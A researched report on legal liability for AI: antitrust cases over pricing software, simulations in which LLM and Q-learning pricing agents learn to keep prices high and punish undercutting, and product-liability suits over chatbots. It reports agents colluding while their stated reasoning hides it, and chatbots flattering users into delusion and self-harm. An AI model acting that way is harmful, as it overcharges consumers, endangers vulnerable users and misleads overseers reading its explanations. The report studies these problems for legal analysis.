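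The guests also alleged that each hotel knew its recommended rates were based on data from all the hotels, and knew that the others knew this too. If so, a hotel could keep its rates high because it expected its rivals to do the same. That shared expectation supplied the connection among the hotels, or "rim", that was missing from the Las Vegas appeal.

The court also found support in the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates, because guests may also gamble. Yet the guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

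That goes too far, because a hotel might decide by itself that fewer guests at higher rates are more profitable, and the Ninth Circuit had treated a similar shift in Las Vegas as ordinary business. Having fewer guests also reduces casino revenue, which makes the shift more suspicious in Atlantic City, but many of the Las Vegas hotels had casinos too.

All sides agreed that the Atlantic City hotels kept the final say over their prices. But the guests alleged that Cendyn discouraged hotels from rejecting its price recommendations, by reserving overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scoring each hotel on how often it used them. They said the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. The Third Circuit reasoned that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they don't always stick to the agreement. It added that a claim might fail if the hotels had routinely departed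 from the recommendations.

The vendor's statements also mattered. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition, and Cendyn had allegedly led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars. A hotel that signed up after hearing this would struggle to argue that it thought it was buying a neutral forecast.

The International Center for Law & Economics supported Cendyn and the hotels, asking whether gas stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The court took the warning seriously but thought the comparison left out the most important allegation, because a spreadsheet does not gather private data from every gas station in town and use it to send each one a price.

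The hotels also argued that they could not have conspired because they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The judges were not persuaded, partly because AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion could begin long after the first hotel signed up. A hotel that bought a harmless tool in 2004 could therefore face liability later, once its rivals had joined and the product had changed.

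Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, raise the possibility that the Supreme Court will need to resolve a conflict between the two appeals court rulings. The conflict is narrower than it looks, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that succeeded in the Atlantic City appeal. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) accordingly describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first by an appeals court to directly address how to plead an algorithmic hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

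The private data is a better explanation for the different results than the 90% acceptance rate, which appeared in both cases. Holland & Knight (2026) also highlights the allegation that the software processed competitors' non-public data together. This remains an allegation, and the Third Circuit stressed that it had reached no conclusion about how the software works.

### Yardi: what the source code showed

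In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (2024), renters sued Yardi and ten apartment owners or operators over the pricing software RENTmaximizer. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case.

Advertising mattered more here than in either hotel case. The renters alleged that Yardi had promoted its software as a way to charge more than a competitive market would allow, and that existing customers had publicly praised it for ending their worries about being underbid. Lasnik treated this as an invitation like the one in *Interstate Circuit*. The renters alleged that landlords accepted it by handing over private data and generally adopting the prices they got back.

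Lasnik also borrowed an argument from the judge in the RealPage renters' case. It makes no sense for a landlord to contribute sensitive data that will help price a competitor's apartments unless it knows it will benefit from the competitor's data in return. This argument is strong for a large landlord with a pricing department, but weaker for a small one that clicked through the software's set-up screens and never thought about where its data went.

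The two judges disagreed about what the renters would have to prove. The RealPage judge had applied the rule of reason, partly because pricing by algorithm was new and economists had not studied it enough. Lasnik applied the per se rule, since price-fixing by competitors is illegal however they do it. But he said the defendants might still win by showing that Yardi had advertised its services differently, that they had supplied no sensitive data, or that they had ignored the recommendations so often that a conspiracy was unlikely.

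In California, other renters brought *Mach v. Yardi* over the same product, by then renamed Revenue IQ. The two sides agreed to investigate first whether the software used one customer's data to recommend prices to another. Yardi handed over its source code. In October 2025, Judge Michael Markman of the Alameda County Superior Court concluded that the software could not do this, and ruled for the defendants. It was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach summary judgment, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025).

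The renters had alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords supplied their data in exchange for prices based on everyone else's. The evidence suggested otherwise. Yardi collected competitors' rents by having agents phone landlords and pretend to be looking for an apartment, and landlords who were tricked into revealing a price had not agreed to share it. One optional feature applied nationwide trends to a building's own data to predict how many apartments would be free in 30 days, but the judge did not think this passed one landlord's confidential rents to another.

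The renters then argued instead that the source of the data did not matter, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm and beat the market. Markman replied that adopting the same software is not itself a violation, and that he had seen no evidence of an agreement among the landlords.

*Mach* suggests that the renters' allegations in *Duffy* may be hard to prove, but it does not show that Lasnik was wrong, because he had to assume that they were true. In March 2026, the renters were opposing Yardi's request for summary judgment (Monterose, *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case*, 2026). Later that month, Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because his court had no jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026).

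Yardi's customers in California won because of Yardi's code. As the developer, Yardi controlled the best evidence of what arrangement its deployers had joined, and it chose to produce that evidence early. A deployer whose vendor kept poor records or fought to keep its code secret could spend years defending the same claim.

### Europe: when a message counts as notice

EU law prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", looser forms of coordination in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. In *Eturas* (January 2016), the EU Court of Justice considered how much the users of a shared system must know to have taken part in a concerted practice.

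Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through an online booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009, its administrator sent them a message through the system's internal mailbox announcing a 3% limit on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the limit automatically. Agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer larger discounts. Lithuania's competition authority fined the system's owner and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

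The court held that sending a message does not, by itself, prove that the recipient knew what it said. But it can support a presumption of knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence also suggests that the recipient knew. The agency must then have a fair chance to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it never received the message or did not open it until later.

An agency that knew about the limit and kept using the system is presumed to have taken part in the plan from the moment it knew. It can rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself from the plan, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above the limit. An agency might not know which competitors received the message, so it does not have to write to all of them. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough.

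Under this rule, a firm that reads about a common limit, dislikes it and does nothing is in much the same position as one that welcomes it. The rule is fairly easy to satisfy, since one email firmly objecting to the limit and a few larger discounts might have protected an agency.

### California and New York change the standard

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. The amendment applies to any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices or other commercial terms. It covers every industry, whether the data is public or private, and both vendors and users can be liable.

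The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another party to adopt its recommended price, even if there is no agreement. Neither ban expressly requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". The conspiracy ban still depends on an agreement, so the old questions about the rim remain. Under the coercion ban, courts may have to decide whether scoring customers on their overrides, as Cendyn allegedly did, amounts to coercion.

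AB 325 also makes it easier to start a Cartwright Act case. Plaintiffs must make a conspiracy plausible, but their complaint does not need to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would not have helped the renters in *Mach*, who survived the motion to dismiss but lost on the evidence. At that later stage, California law does require evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

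New York's law, signed in October 2025 and in force since December, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that collects information such as rents or supply levels from two or more owners or managers, analyzes it and recommends rents or lease terms. A vendor is liable if it knowingly or with reckless disregard uses such software to facilitate an agreement not to compete. The law treats a landlord as having entered such an agreement if it knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents based on the software's recommendations.

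Under New York's law, a tenant or prosecutor no longer has to show that landlords made commitments to one another, only that a landlord knew what kind of software it was using or consciously ignored the risk. Yardi's method of phoning landlords for their rents, which helped its customers in California, might not protect them in New York.

RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by restricting even advice based on public data. The objection has some force when the software only analyzes advertised rents, but is much less convincing when competitors feed their private leases into the same system.

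### What a deployer has to know about an AI tool

The courts asked about simple facts, such as whose data the algorithm used, whether rivals were taking part, and what the vendor had promised. None asked whether the hotel or landlord understood the algorithm, so a deployer will get little help from arguing that its AI model is a black box. A landlord can be unable to explain how a model reached a rent of $1,850 and still know that it used the signed leases of the building across the street.

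Under federal law, buying a popular AI pricing tool is not enough to make a landlord part of a conspiracy. The landlord risks liability when it knows that competitors are contributing private data for their common benefit and follows the resulting prices, expecting them to do the same. New York requires less, because a landlord there can be liable for recklessly failing to find out. Wilson Sonsini's *Latest Ruling Relating to Pricing Software Highlights Antitrust Risks* (2024) advises companies to get antitrust advice before using or supplying such software, particularly if it uses competitors' prices or supply data.

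Asking once, before signing the contract, may not be enough when an AI product changes every few weeks. Suppose a vendor announces in its release notes that its rent-setting agent will now learn from all its customers' current leases. A landlord who reads the note and leaves the agent running has received a message similar to the one in *Eturas*. The landlord would be safer objecting in writing, turning the feature off if possible, and keeping a record of any prices they rejected. A landlord who never opened the note would have a better defense in Europe than in New York, where a court might ask why they had stopped reading the vendor's notices.

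It is hard to show that landlords had this kind of knowledge if their pricing agents reach high prices without private data, a common vendor or any promise that rivals will follow. In that case, the landlords may never have received an invitation to collude that they could have refused.

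## Who answers when pricing algorithms learn to collude by themselves?

Two landlords on the same street can each run a pricing agent that sees only advertised rents and is instructed only to maximize profit. The agents share no data, and the landlords don't communicate. In simulated markets, such programs have often settled on prices above the competitive level. Evidence from real markets is much more limited, though a study of German gas stations found a pattern consistent with this. If the landlords' agents raised rents this way, US antitrust law would probably hold neither the developers nor the landlords liable.

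### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Several of the main experiments use the same simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and in each period they set their prices at the same time. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, but some choose the more expensive one and some buy nothing.

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can then earn more by changing its price alone. A single company that owned both sellers would charge $1.92, the joint monopoly price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, give the demand formula for this market, and these approximate profits per period follow from it:

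| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.80 | $33.80 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.20 | $20.10 |

When both sellers charge $1.92, A can gain $7.40 by cutting its price to $1.66. If they competed only once, each would have a reason to undercut the other, and prices would fall to $1.47.

But the sellers meet repeatedly, so they can follow a simple rule that Harrington (2019) describes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Each seller charges the high price until one of them undercuts. Both then charge the competitive price for one period before returning to the high price. Seller A still gains $7.40 from undercutting, but in the next period it earns $22.30 instead of $33.80, a loss of $11.50. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable unless A values a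 dollar next period at less than about 65 cents today.

For Harrington, as for other economists, this scheme of reward and punishment is what collusion means.

### Programs that learned to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs could discover such a scheme by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates how much profit a given price will bring, now and later, after a given set of recent prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It then updates the entry it used:

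new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose the old estimate is $600, and the latest profit plus the weighted future value comes to $640. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is $604.

The programs started with no instructions to collude and no information about the market. Across experiments of 1,000 sessions each, they typically reached prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. They also learned to punish a price cut by lowering prices for a limited time, then gradually returning them to their earlier level. Collusion weakened with more competitors, but was still substantial with three or four.

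The programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning. Harrington reports that in an early version of the work, with only two possible prices, collusion took an average of 165,000 periods to appear. That is about 115 days for an online seller that changes its price every minute, and about 450 years for a landlord who changes it daily. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices started rising long before learning ended, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

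### A pattern at German gas stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in real prices, using data on every gas station in Germany from 2016 to 2018. No public record showed which stations used pricing software, so they inferred that a station had adopted it if at least two of three measures shifted suddenly within four weeks: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017, when such software was becoming widely available.

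Stations that adopted pricing algorithms increased their margins by about 9% on average, but those with no competitor in their ZIP code saw no significant change. In ZIP codes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins were about 38%, or 3.2 cents per liter, higher than where neither had. Better forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped stations without competitors too.

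The timing is also consistent with learning. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then, stations had become quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its price increases. Assad and colleagues published a later version of the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

The researchers could not see the software, which weakens their finding. A developer might have written a rule to match every price cut immediately. Such a rule would discourage undercutting without any learning, and the developer's own choice would then be the likely cause. The year's delay counts against this explanation, but a late software update or a change of settings by the stations could also account for it.

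### The deployer's prompt

Language models don't need the long learning period, because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put a separate GPT-4 agent in control of each of the two sellers in the market described above. Each agent saw its cost, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could not send messages and were not told that their rival was a program.

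The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The "profit prompt" added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the "undercutting prompt" instead mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Each version ran 21 times for 300 periods. With the undercutting prompt, the average price ended at about $1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices and total profits close to the monopoly level.

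A landlord could write either sentence without thinking about competitors. The undercutting prompt gave the agent no new information, since agents with the profit prompt also answered, 20 times out of 20, that lower prices usually sell more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on, as those with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's notes. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Adding sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

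In one attempt to lower prices, the researchers prompted agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future punishment less of a deterrent. The average price barely moved, and agents wrote about price wars more often. So a deployer may not be able to foresee the effects of a prompt it controls.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it said it would not. The researchers warn that prices could end up too high "despite all merchants having acted in good faith".

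### Newer models and larger markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt. The average price was $1.79, still well above the competitive $1.47. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested markets with three sellers and found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another frontier model all kept prices above the competitive level. Small open models mostly did not, which suggests that greater capability does not keep prices competitive.

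Newer results differ on how much the prompt matters. With DeepSeek-V3.1, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* found prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, changing the prompt made no statistically significant difference to the frontier models. If the second result holds up in larger tests, deployers have less control than the GPT-4 experiment implied, and the model's training matters more.

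Software can also write the prompts that pricing agents follow. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process revised agents' prompts to increase profit. The resulting agents colluded more stably, including in markets new to them. Their prompts now included tactics such as keeping a stable discount relative to rivals. A vendor that offered this tuning as a feature could spread collusive instructions that no person had written.

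Collusion may be weaker in markets with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and only 3% with five. Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program. But *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found high prices with five sellers, all using GPT-4, in a market where firms chose how much to produce. The leading firms cut production, which raised the price for everyone. So a town with many landlords isn't necessarily safe from collusion, particularly if most of them use the same few models.

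### Is it collusion or just high prices?

High prices in a simulation can mean that the programs are bad at competing. In a 2008 experiment, programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits could not have been colluding in Harrington's sense, yet they reduced output even more than programs that could have punished one another. According to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, skeptics such as Schwalbe also objected that the early simulations did not use economists' standard model of collusion.

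Calvano and colleagues answered both points by using something close to the standard model and examining the strategies as well as the prices. They argue that the distinction matters in practice because firms would soon drop a program that was bad at making money. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* gives a similar answer for language models. Its agents chose the most profitable level of investment 99.8% of the time, so they could probably have found the competitive outcome, though choosing an investment level may be much easier than predicting four rivals.

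The evidence of punishment is also weaker for language models than for Q-learning. With the profit prompt, Fish and colleagues found that when one GPT-4 agent cut its price by a dollar, the other's next price was about 10 cents lower. With the undercutting prompt, it was about 2 cents lower. Even at the higher rate, A's 26-cent cut in the earlier example would lead B to cut its price by less than 3 cents, far too little to make undercutting unprofitable.

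That estimate is an average over ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond more strongly to a deep cut. Or the agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rivals would never have started. Tenants would pay the same inflated rent in either case, but a law aimed at punishment schemes might apply only if the rivals would actually have punished a cut.

### Why antitrust law may reach neither party

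Harrington describes price-fixing as a sequence: communication leads to collusion, which leads to high prices. US law generally prohibits only the communication, so parallel conduct alone is lawful. Judges have accepted this reluctantly, because they cannot see why a manager chose a price and because, as Stephen Breyer wrote when he was an appeals court judge, it is hard to order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

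Learned collusion involves no communication between competitors. A landlord who independently bought a pricing program and did not expect it to collude has reached no agreement with the landlord across the street. Even if the landlord later notices that their two programs have stopped undercutting each other and leaves them running, a human manager could lawfully do the same. The developer sold a general pricing tool, organized nothing among its customers, and may not even know that they compete.

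Harrington doubts that a court would accept that the programs themselves had made an agreement, because an agreement requires mutual understanding. Some lawyers respond that software is always the product of its programmers, who could make it obey antitrust law. Harrington answers that obeying the law only requires the programs not to communicate in prohibited ways, and these programs do nothing except set prices.

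The answer could change if agents can send each other messages. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models communicated to collude. Courts look for evidence of an agreement, and such messages might provide it. A company can already be criminally liable for price-fixing by an employee who disobeyed its instructions, so a court would have to decide whether to treat an AI agent the same way.

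US enforcers have become tougher, but they still require an agreement among competitors. In 2017 the Justice Department thought that firms independently adopting similar algorithms were unlikely to be liable. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and said intent lay in the human decision to rely on a system. But the speech's main example was competitors who knowingly feed private data into the same model, and Glad called an agreement the "hinge" of these cases. A landlord that uses a separate agent and only public data would have to answer more questions, but might still not be liable.

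EU law has a similar gap. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines how self-learning programs could coordinate prices without the knowledge of the companies using them, and why the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements is hard to apply to such cases. New York's rent law might handle these cases better because it covers reckless use of pricing software, but courts would have to decide whether an agent that collects rivals' advertised rents counts as such software.

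### Banning programs that punish price cuts

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. He argues that courts tolerate unspoken collusion because they can't know what a manager was thinking, but they can examine a program. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban through its existing power over "unfair methods of competition".

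The hard part is deciding which properties to ban. A program may need rivals' prices to estimate demand, so a ban on using them would be too broad. Harrington would target programs that set prices to influence how rivals respond, for example by rewarding rivals' high prices and punishing low ones. The useful functions of pricing software, such as predicting demand and adjusting to costs, do not seem to depend on influencing rivals.

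Any test for collusion will make mistakes. Harrington suggests comparing how often a test flags collusive programs with how often it flags competitive ones. Suppose it flags 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones, a ratio of 20 to 1. If 10 programs out of 1,000 collude, the test will correctly flag 8 but also flag about 40 competitive ones. It would be much fairer to use the test only where prices already look suspicious.

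The proposal assumes that a regulator or court can detect the banned property. An inspector can read a Q-learning program's pricing rule from its table of estimates, but a language model has no such table. Harrington's alternative is to hold costs and demand constant, feed the program different rival prices, and see how it responds. To test a language model this way, the inspector would also need the exact model version from the developer, and the prompt and saved notes from the deployer. If GPT-4's agents kept prices high because they expected punishment for cutting them, but little punishment actually occurred, an inspector might find nothing that the ban covers.

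### Testing before release

To decide what to ban, Harrington would run learning programs in simulated markets, identify what distinguishes the collusive ones, and then check that prohibiting it lowers prices without distorting competition. Regulators could require developers to run similar simulations before they sell a pricing product. This need not cost much, since the experiments in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* cost roughly $100 in model usage fees.

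This remedy assumes that the developer can reproduce the conditions that cause collusion. The company that trained a general model would struggle to do so because it doesn't know the landlord's prompt or the rivals' software. The system builder could more easily test its rent-setting agent against copies of itself and other common programs. Even if the agent passed those tests, it might still collude after a deployer rewrote the prompt.

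A developer that finds a problem also has to fix it, and a warning in the prompt may not be enough. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices closer to the competitive level. But the experimenter could calculate that level exactly, while a developer or court would have to estimate it. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect, but a pricing firm cannot add competitors to its customers' markets.

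### Making deployers watch their prices

Deployers could have a duty to monitor their agents. Harrington suggests that managers have their software run regular tests for prohibited behavior, and Glad expects companies to understand how their pricing technology works. A landlord could, for instance, check every month how the agent would react if the building across the street cut its rent by $100. The landlord controls what this test requires, and the test could reveal a problem that developed after the software was sold.

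It is less realistic to expect a landlord to recognize collusion from prices alone. Higher profits look like a sign that the product works, so the landlord has little reason to investigate. Assad and colleagues needed price data from the whole country to find the pattern at German gas stations. A station owner who saw margins rise a year after buying the software could easily have attributed the increase to good management.

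Reading the agent's explanations is not a reliable alternative. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned price wars. *Faithful yet Collusive* also found no sign that models whose stated reasoning better matched their behavior colluded less. GPT-5 had the best match of the models tested and the second-highest level of collusion.

Public authorities are better placed to spot a pattern across a market. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* discusses cartel screening, which looks for suspicious patterns in market data. German gas stations have had to report price changes to a public authority in real time since 2013. Landlords could report rents in a similar way. If an authority then saw margins rise only where competing buildings both used pricing agents, it could demand the prompts and logs from the landlords and the model version from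 the developer.

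## When is a model a defective product, and whose product is it?

Product liability claims depend on whether a firm sold something dangerous, so unlike antitrust claims, they don't require proof of an agreement between firms. But they will rarely help a tenant who overpays by $100 a month because a landlord's pricing agent has learned to keep rents high. The tenant has lost only money, and US product liability typically covers physical injury and property damage. Negligence claims face a similar obstacle, because courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss and leave such disputes to contract law, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024).

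The main AI cases therefore concern people who died or were harmed after long conversations with chatbots. Courts have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In one case, a court also had to decide whether a company could be liable for supplying the technology behind someone else's app.

### Manufacturing, design and warnings

US law recognizes three kinds of product defect, which Sharkey (2024) describes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode. Liability for these defects is strict. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint, so every copy has it. A failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a risk that wasn't obvious.

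Emergent misbehavior is hard to describe as a manufacturing defect, because every customer uses the same trained model and no copy has a flaw the others lack. A claimant could try treating the developer's written rules for the model as its intended design. A model that flatters users in breach of those rules would then have a manufacturing defect, and the developer would be liable however careful it had been. Courts are more likely to call this a design defect, since the tendency is present in every copy.

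The rules on warnings are easier to apply. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes might be enough for someone checking a recipe, but it doesn't cover the risk that weeks of conversation could make a delusion worse.

Courts have used two tests for design defects. Under the older consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most courts now use some form of the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the product's useful features.

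Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted this strict requirement. Claimants usually offer an alternative anyway, because it is the clearest way to show that the maker could have avoided the harm. California, where the largest group of suits against OpenAI is pending, lets claimants use either test. Under the state's 1978 *Barker v. Lull* decision, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

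### A delusion and five alternative designs

Suppose a man starts asking a chatbot about number patterns he has noticed on license plates. The chatbot calls his observations insightful, remembers them and brings them up the next day. After three weeks and 2,000 messages, he believes strangers are sending him coded threats, and the chatbot has told him he is right to be afraid. He runs into traffic to escape a car he thinks is following him, and is badly hurt.

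The man is invented, but real claimants describe similar experiences. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

Lawyers for several other claimants listed the features they consider dangerous in a petition included in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They named a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, persistent efforts to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour. These complaints suggest several alternative designs:

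| Alternative design | How it might have helped the man | What other users might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to agree less | It questions his first theory | Some warmth, and some patience with unusual but correct ideas |
| Turn off memory between conversations | The delusion doesn't carry over to the next day | Help with long projects |
| Remove human mannerisms | He is less likely to treat it as a trusted friend | A style that many people enjoy |
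| Detect signs of delusion and respond differently | It stops agreeing and suggests help | Uninterrupted work for novelists and others who only sound delusional |
| End conversations after an hour | The story has less time to build up | Long sessions of coding or research |

The test compares the chatbot with and without each change. A developer can't win just by showing that chatbots are useful, because the safer design would keep most of the benefit.

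Suppose ten million people a year have long conversations with this chatbot and one in 100,000 suffers a serious injury like the man's. At $500,000 each, those 100 injuries cost $50 million. A detector that prevents half of them saves $25 million. If it costs $8 million to run and its false alarms cost users another $1 million in lost usefulness, the benefit far exceeds the cost, and a design without it is defective. A one-hour limit might prevent 60% of the injuries and save $30 million. But if the limit costs each user just $6 a year in lost usefulness, the total cost is $60 million, and leaving it out is not a defect.

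These figures are made up, and a real claimant would struggle to find reliable ones because the developer holds the conversation records needed to estimate how often such injuries happen and how many harmless users a detector would interrupt.

A claimant also has to show that the alternative was feasible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege in their complaint that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. The comparison shows that OpenAI can interrupt a conversation. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can do so at the right moment, since a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognize than a growing delusion.

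Sometimes the developer has already built an alternative design. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it restored an earlier version. A person harmed during the few days the update was live could offer that earlier version as the safer design. Under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), claimants in California can also use later safety improvements as evidence of a design defect, though not of negligence.

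Causation may be the hardest part. The man's lawyers could replay his messages to a less agreeable version of the model and see how it replied. But after the first skeptical answer, he might have typed something different, gone to another chatbot or stopped altogether. The developer could also argue that his illness would have followed the same course without the model. The chat log is still better evidence than most claimants have, because it records what the product did at every step.

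### Product, service or speech?

Courts do this weighing only if a chatbot is a product. They have traditionally separated products, which are subject to strict liability, from services and ideas, which are not. Sharkey illustrates how fine the distinction can be with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case about readers who fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court rejected their product liability claim because the book's content was "pure thought and expression". Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them because a pilot uses a chart directly, like a tool. Sharkey reports that an AI system has since put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether its output was more like the book or the charts.

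Sharkey would drop this approach and ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. On that view, ChatGPT resembles off-the-shelf software, because millions of people start with the same system. An agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents to imitate its style looks more like a custom service. The more a model is customized for one deployer, the weaker the product liability claim could become, even if the original model caused the harm.

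Courts first faced this question with social media, and they disagreed about whether platforms are products. Sharkey describes a California state court that refused to treat them as products, partly because each user's experience was different. A federal court in the same state examined the platforms feature by feature and let claims proceed over endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time, among other things. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts are now extending this focus on design to chatbots.

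The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. He became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

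In May 2025, the court refused to dismiss most of the case. It treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about sexual content and remarks about suicide in some conversations, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The court reasoned that these alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

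This distinction works well for a missing age check, but it is harder to apply to a model's tendency to flatter people. The tendency appears only in what the model writes, so a developer can call it expression. But it is more like a design feature than an idea, because it affects conversations about license plates, business plans and medicine, and the developer can strengthen or weaken it through training. A claim over one false sentence about license plates would be closer to the mushroom case.

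The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, because users have a right to receive it. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech. A later court with a fuller record could decide that they do.

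The Florida ruling binds no other court. The EU has settled much of the issue with a new product liability directive that expressly covers software.

### OpenAI in state and federal court

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed safety measures, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

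OpenAI's argument about misuse may not be enough under the risk-utility test. If many teenagers can get around a safeguard, a stronger one is an obvious alternative design. The chatbot's repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, though its value depends on what else the chatbot wrote in the same conversations.

On February 3, 2026, a judge combined *Raine* with 11 other cases for joint handling before trial and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the move, and the Raines had opposed it. The litigation was still being organized six months later, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

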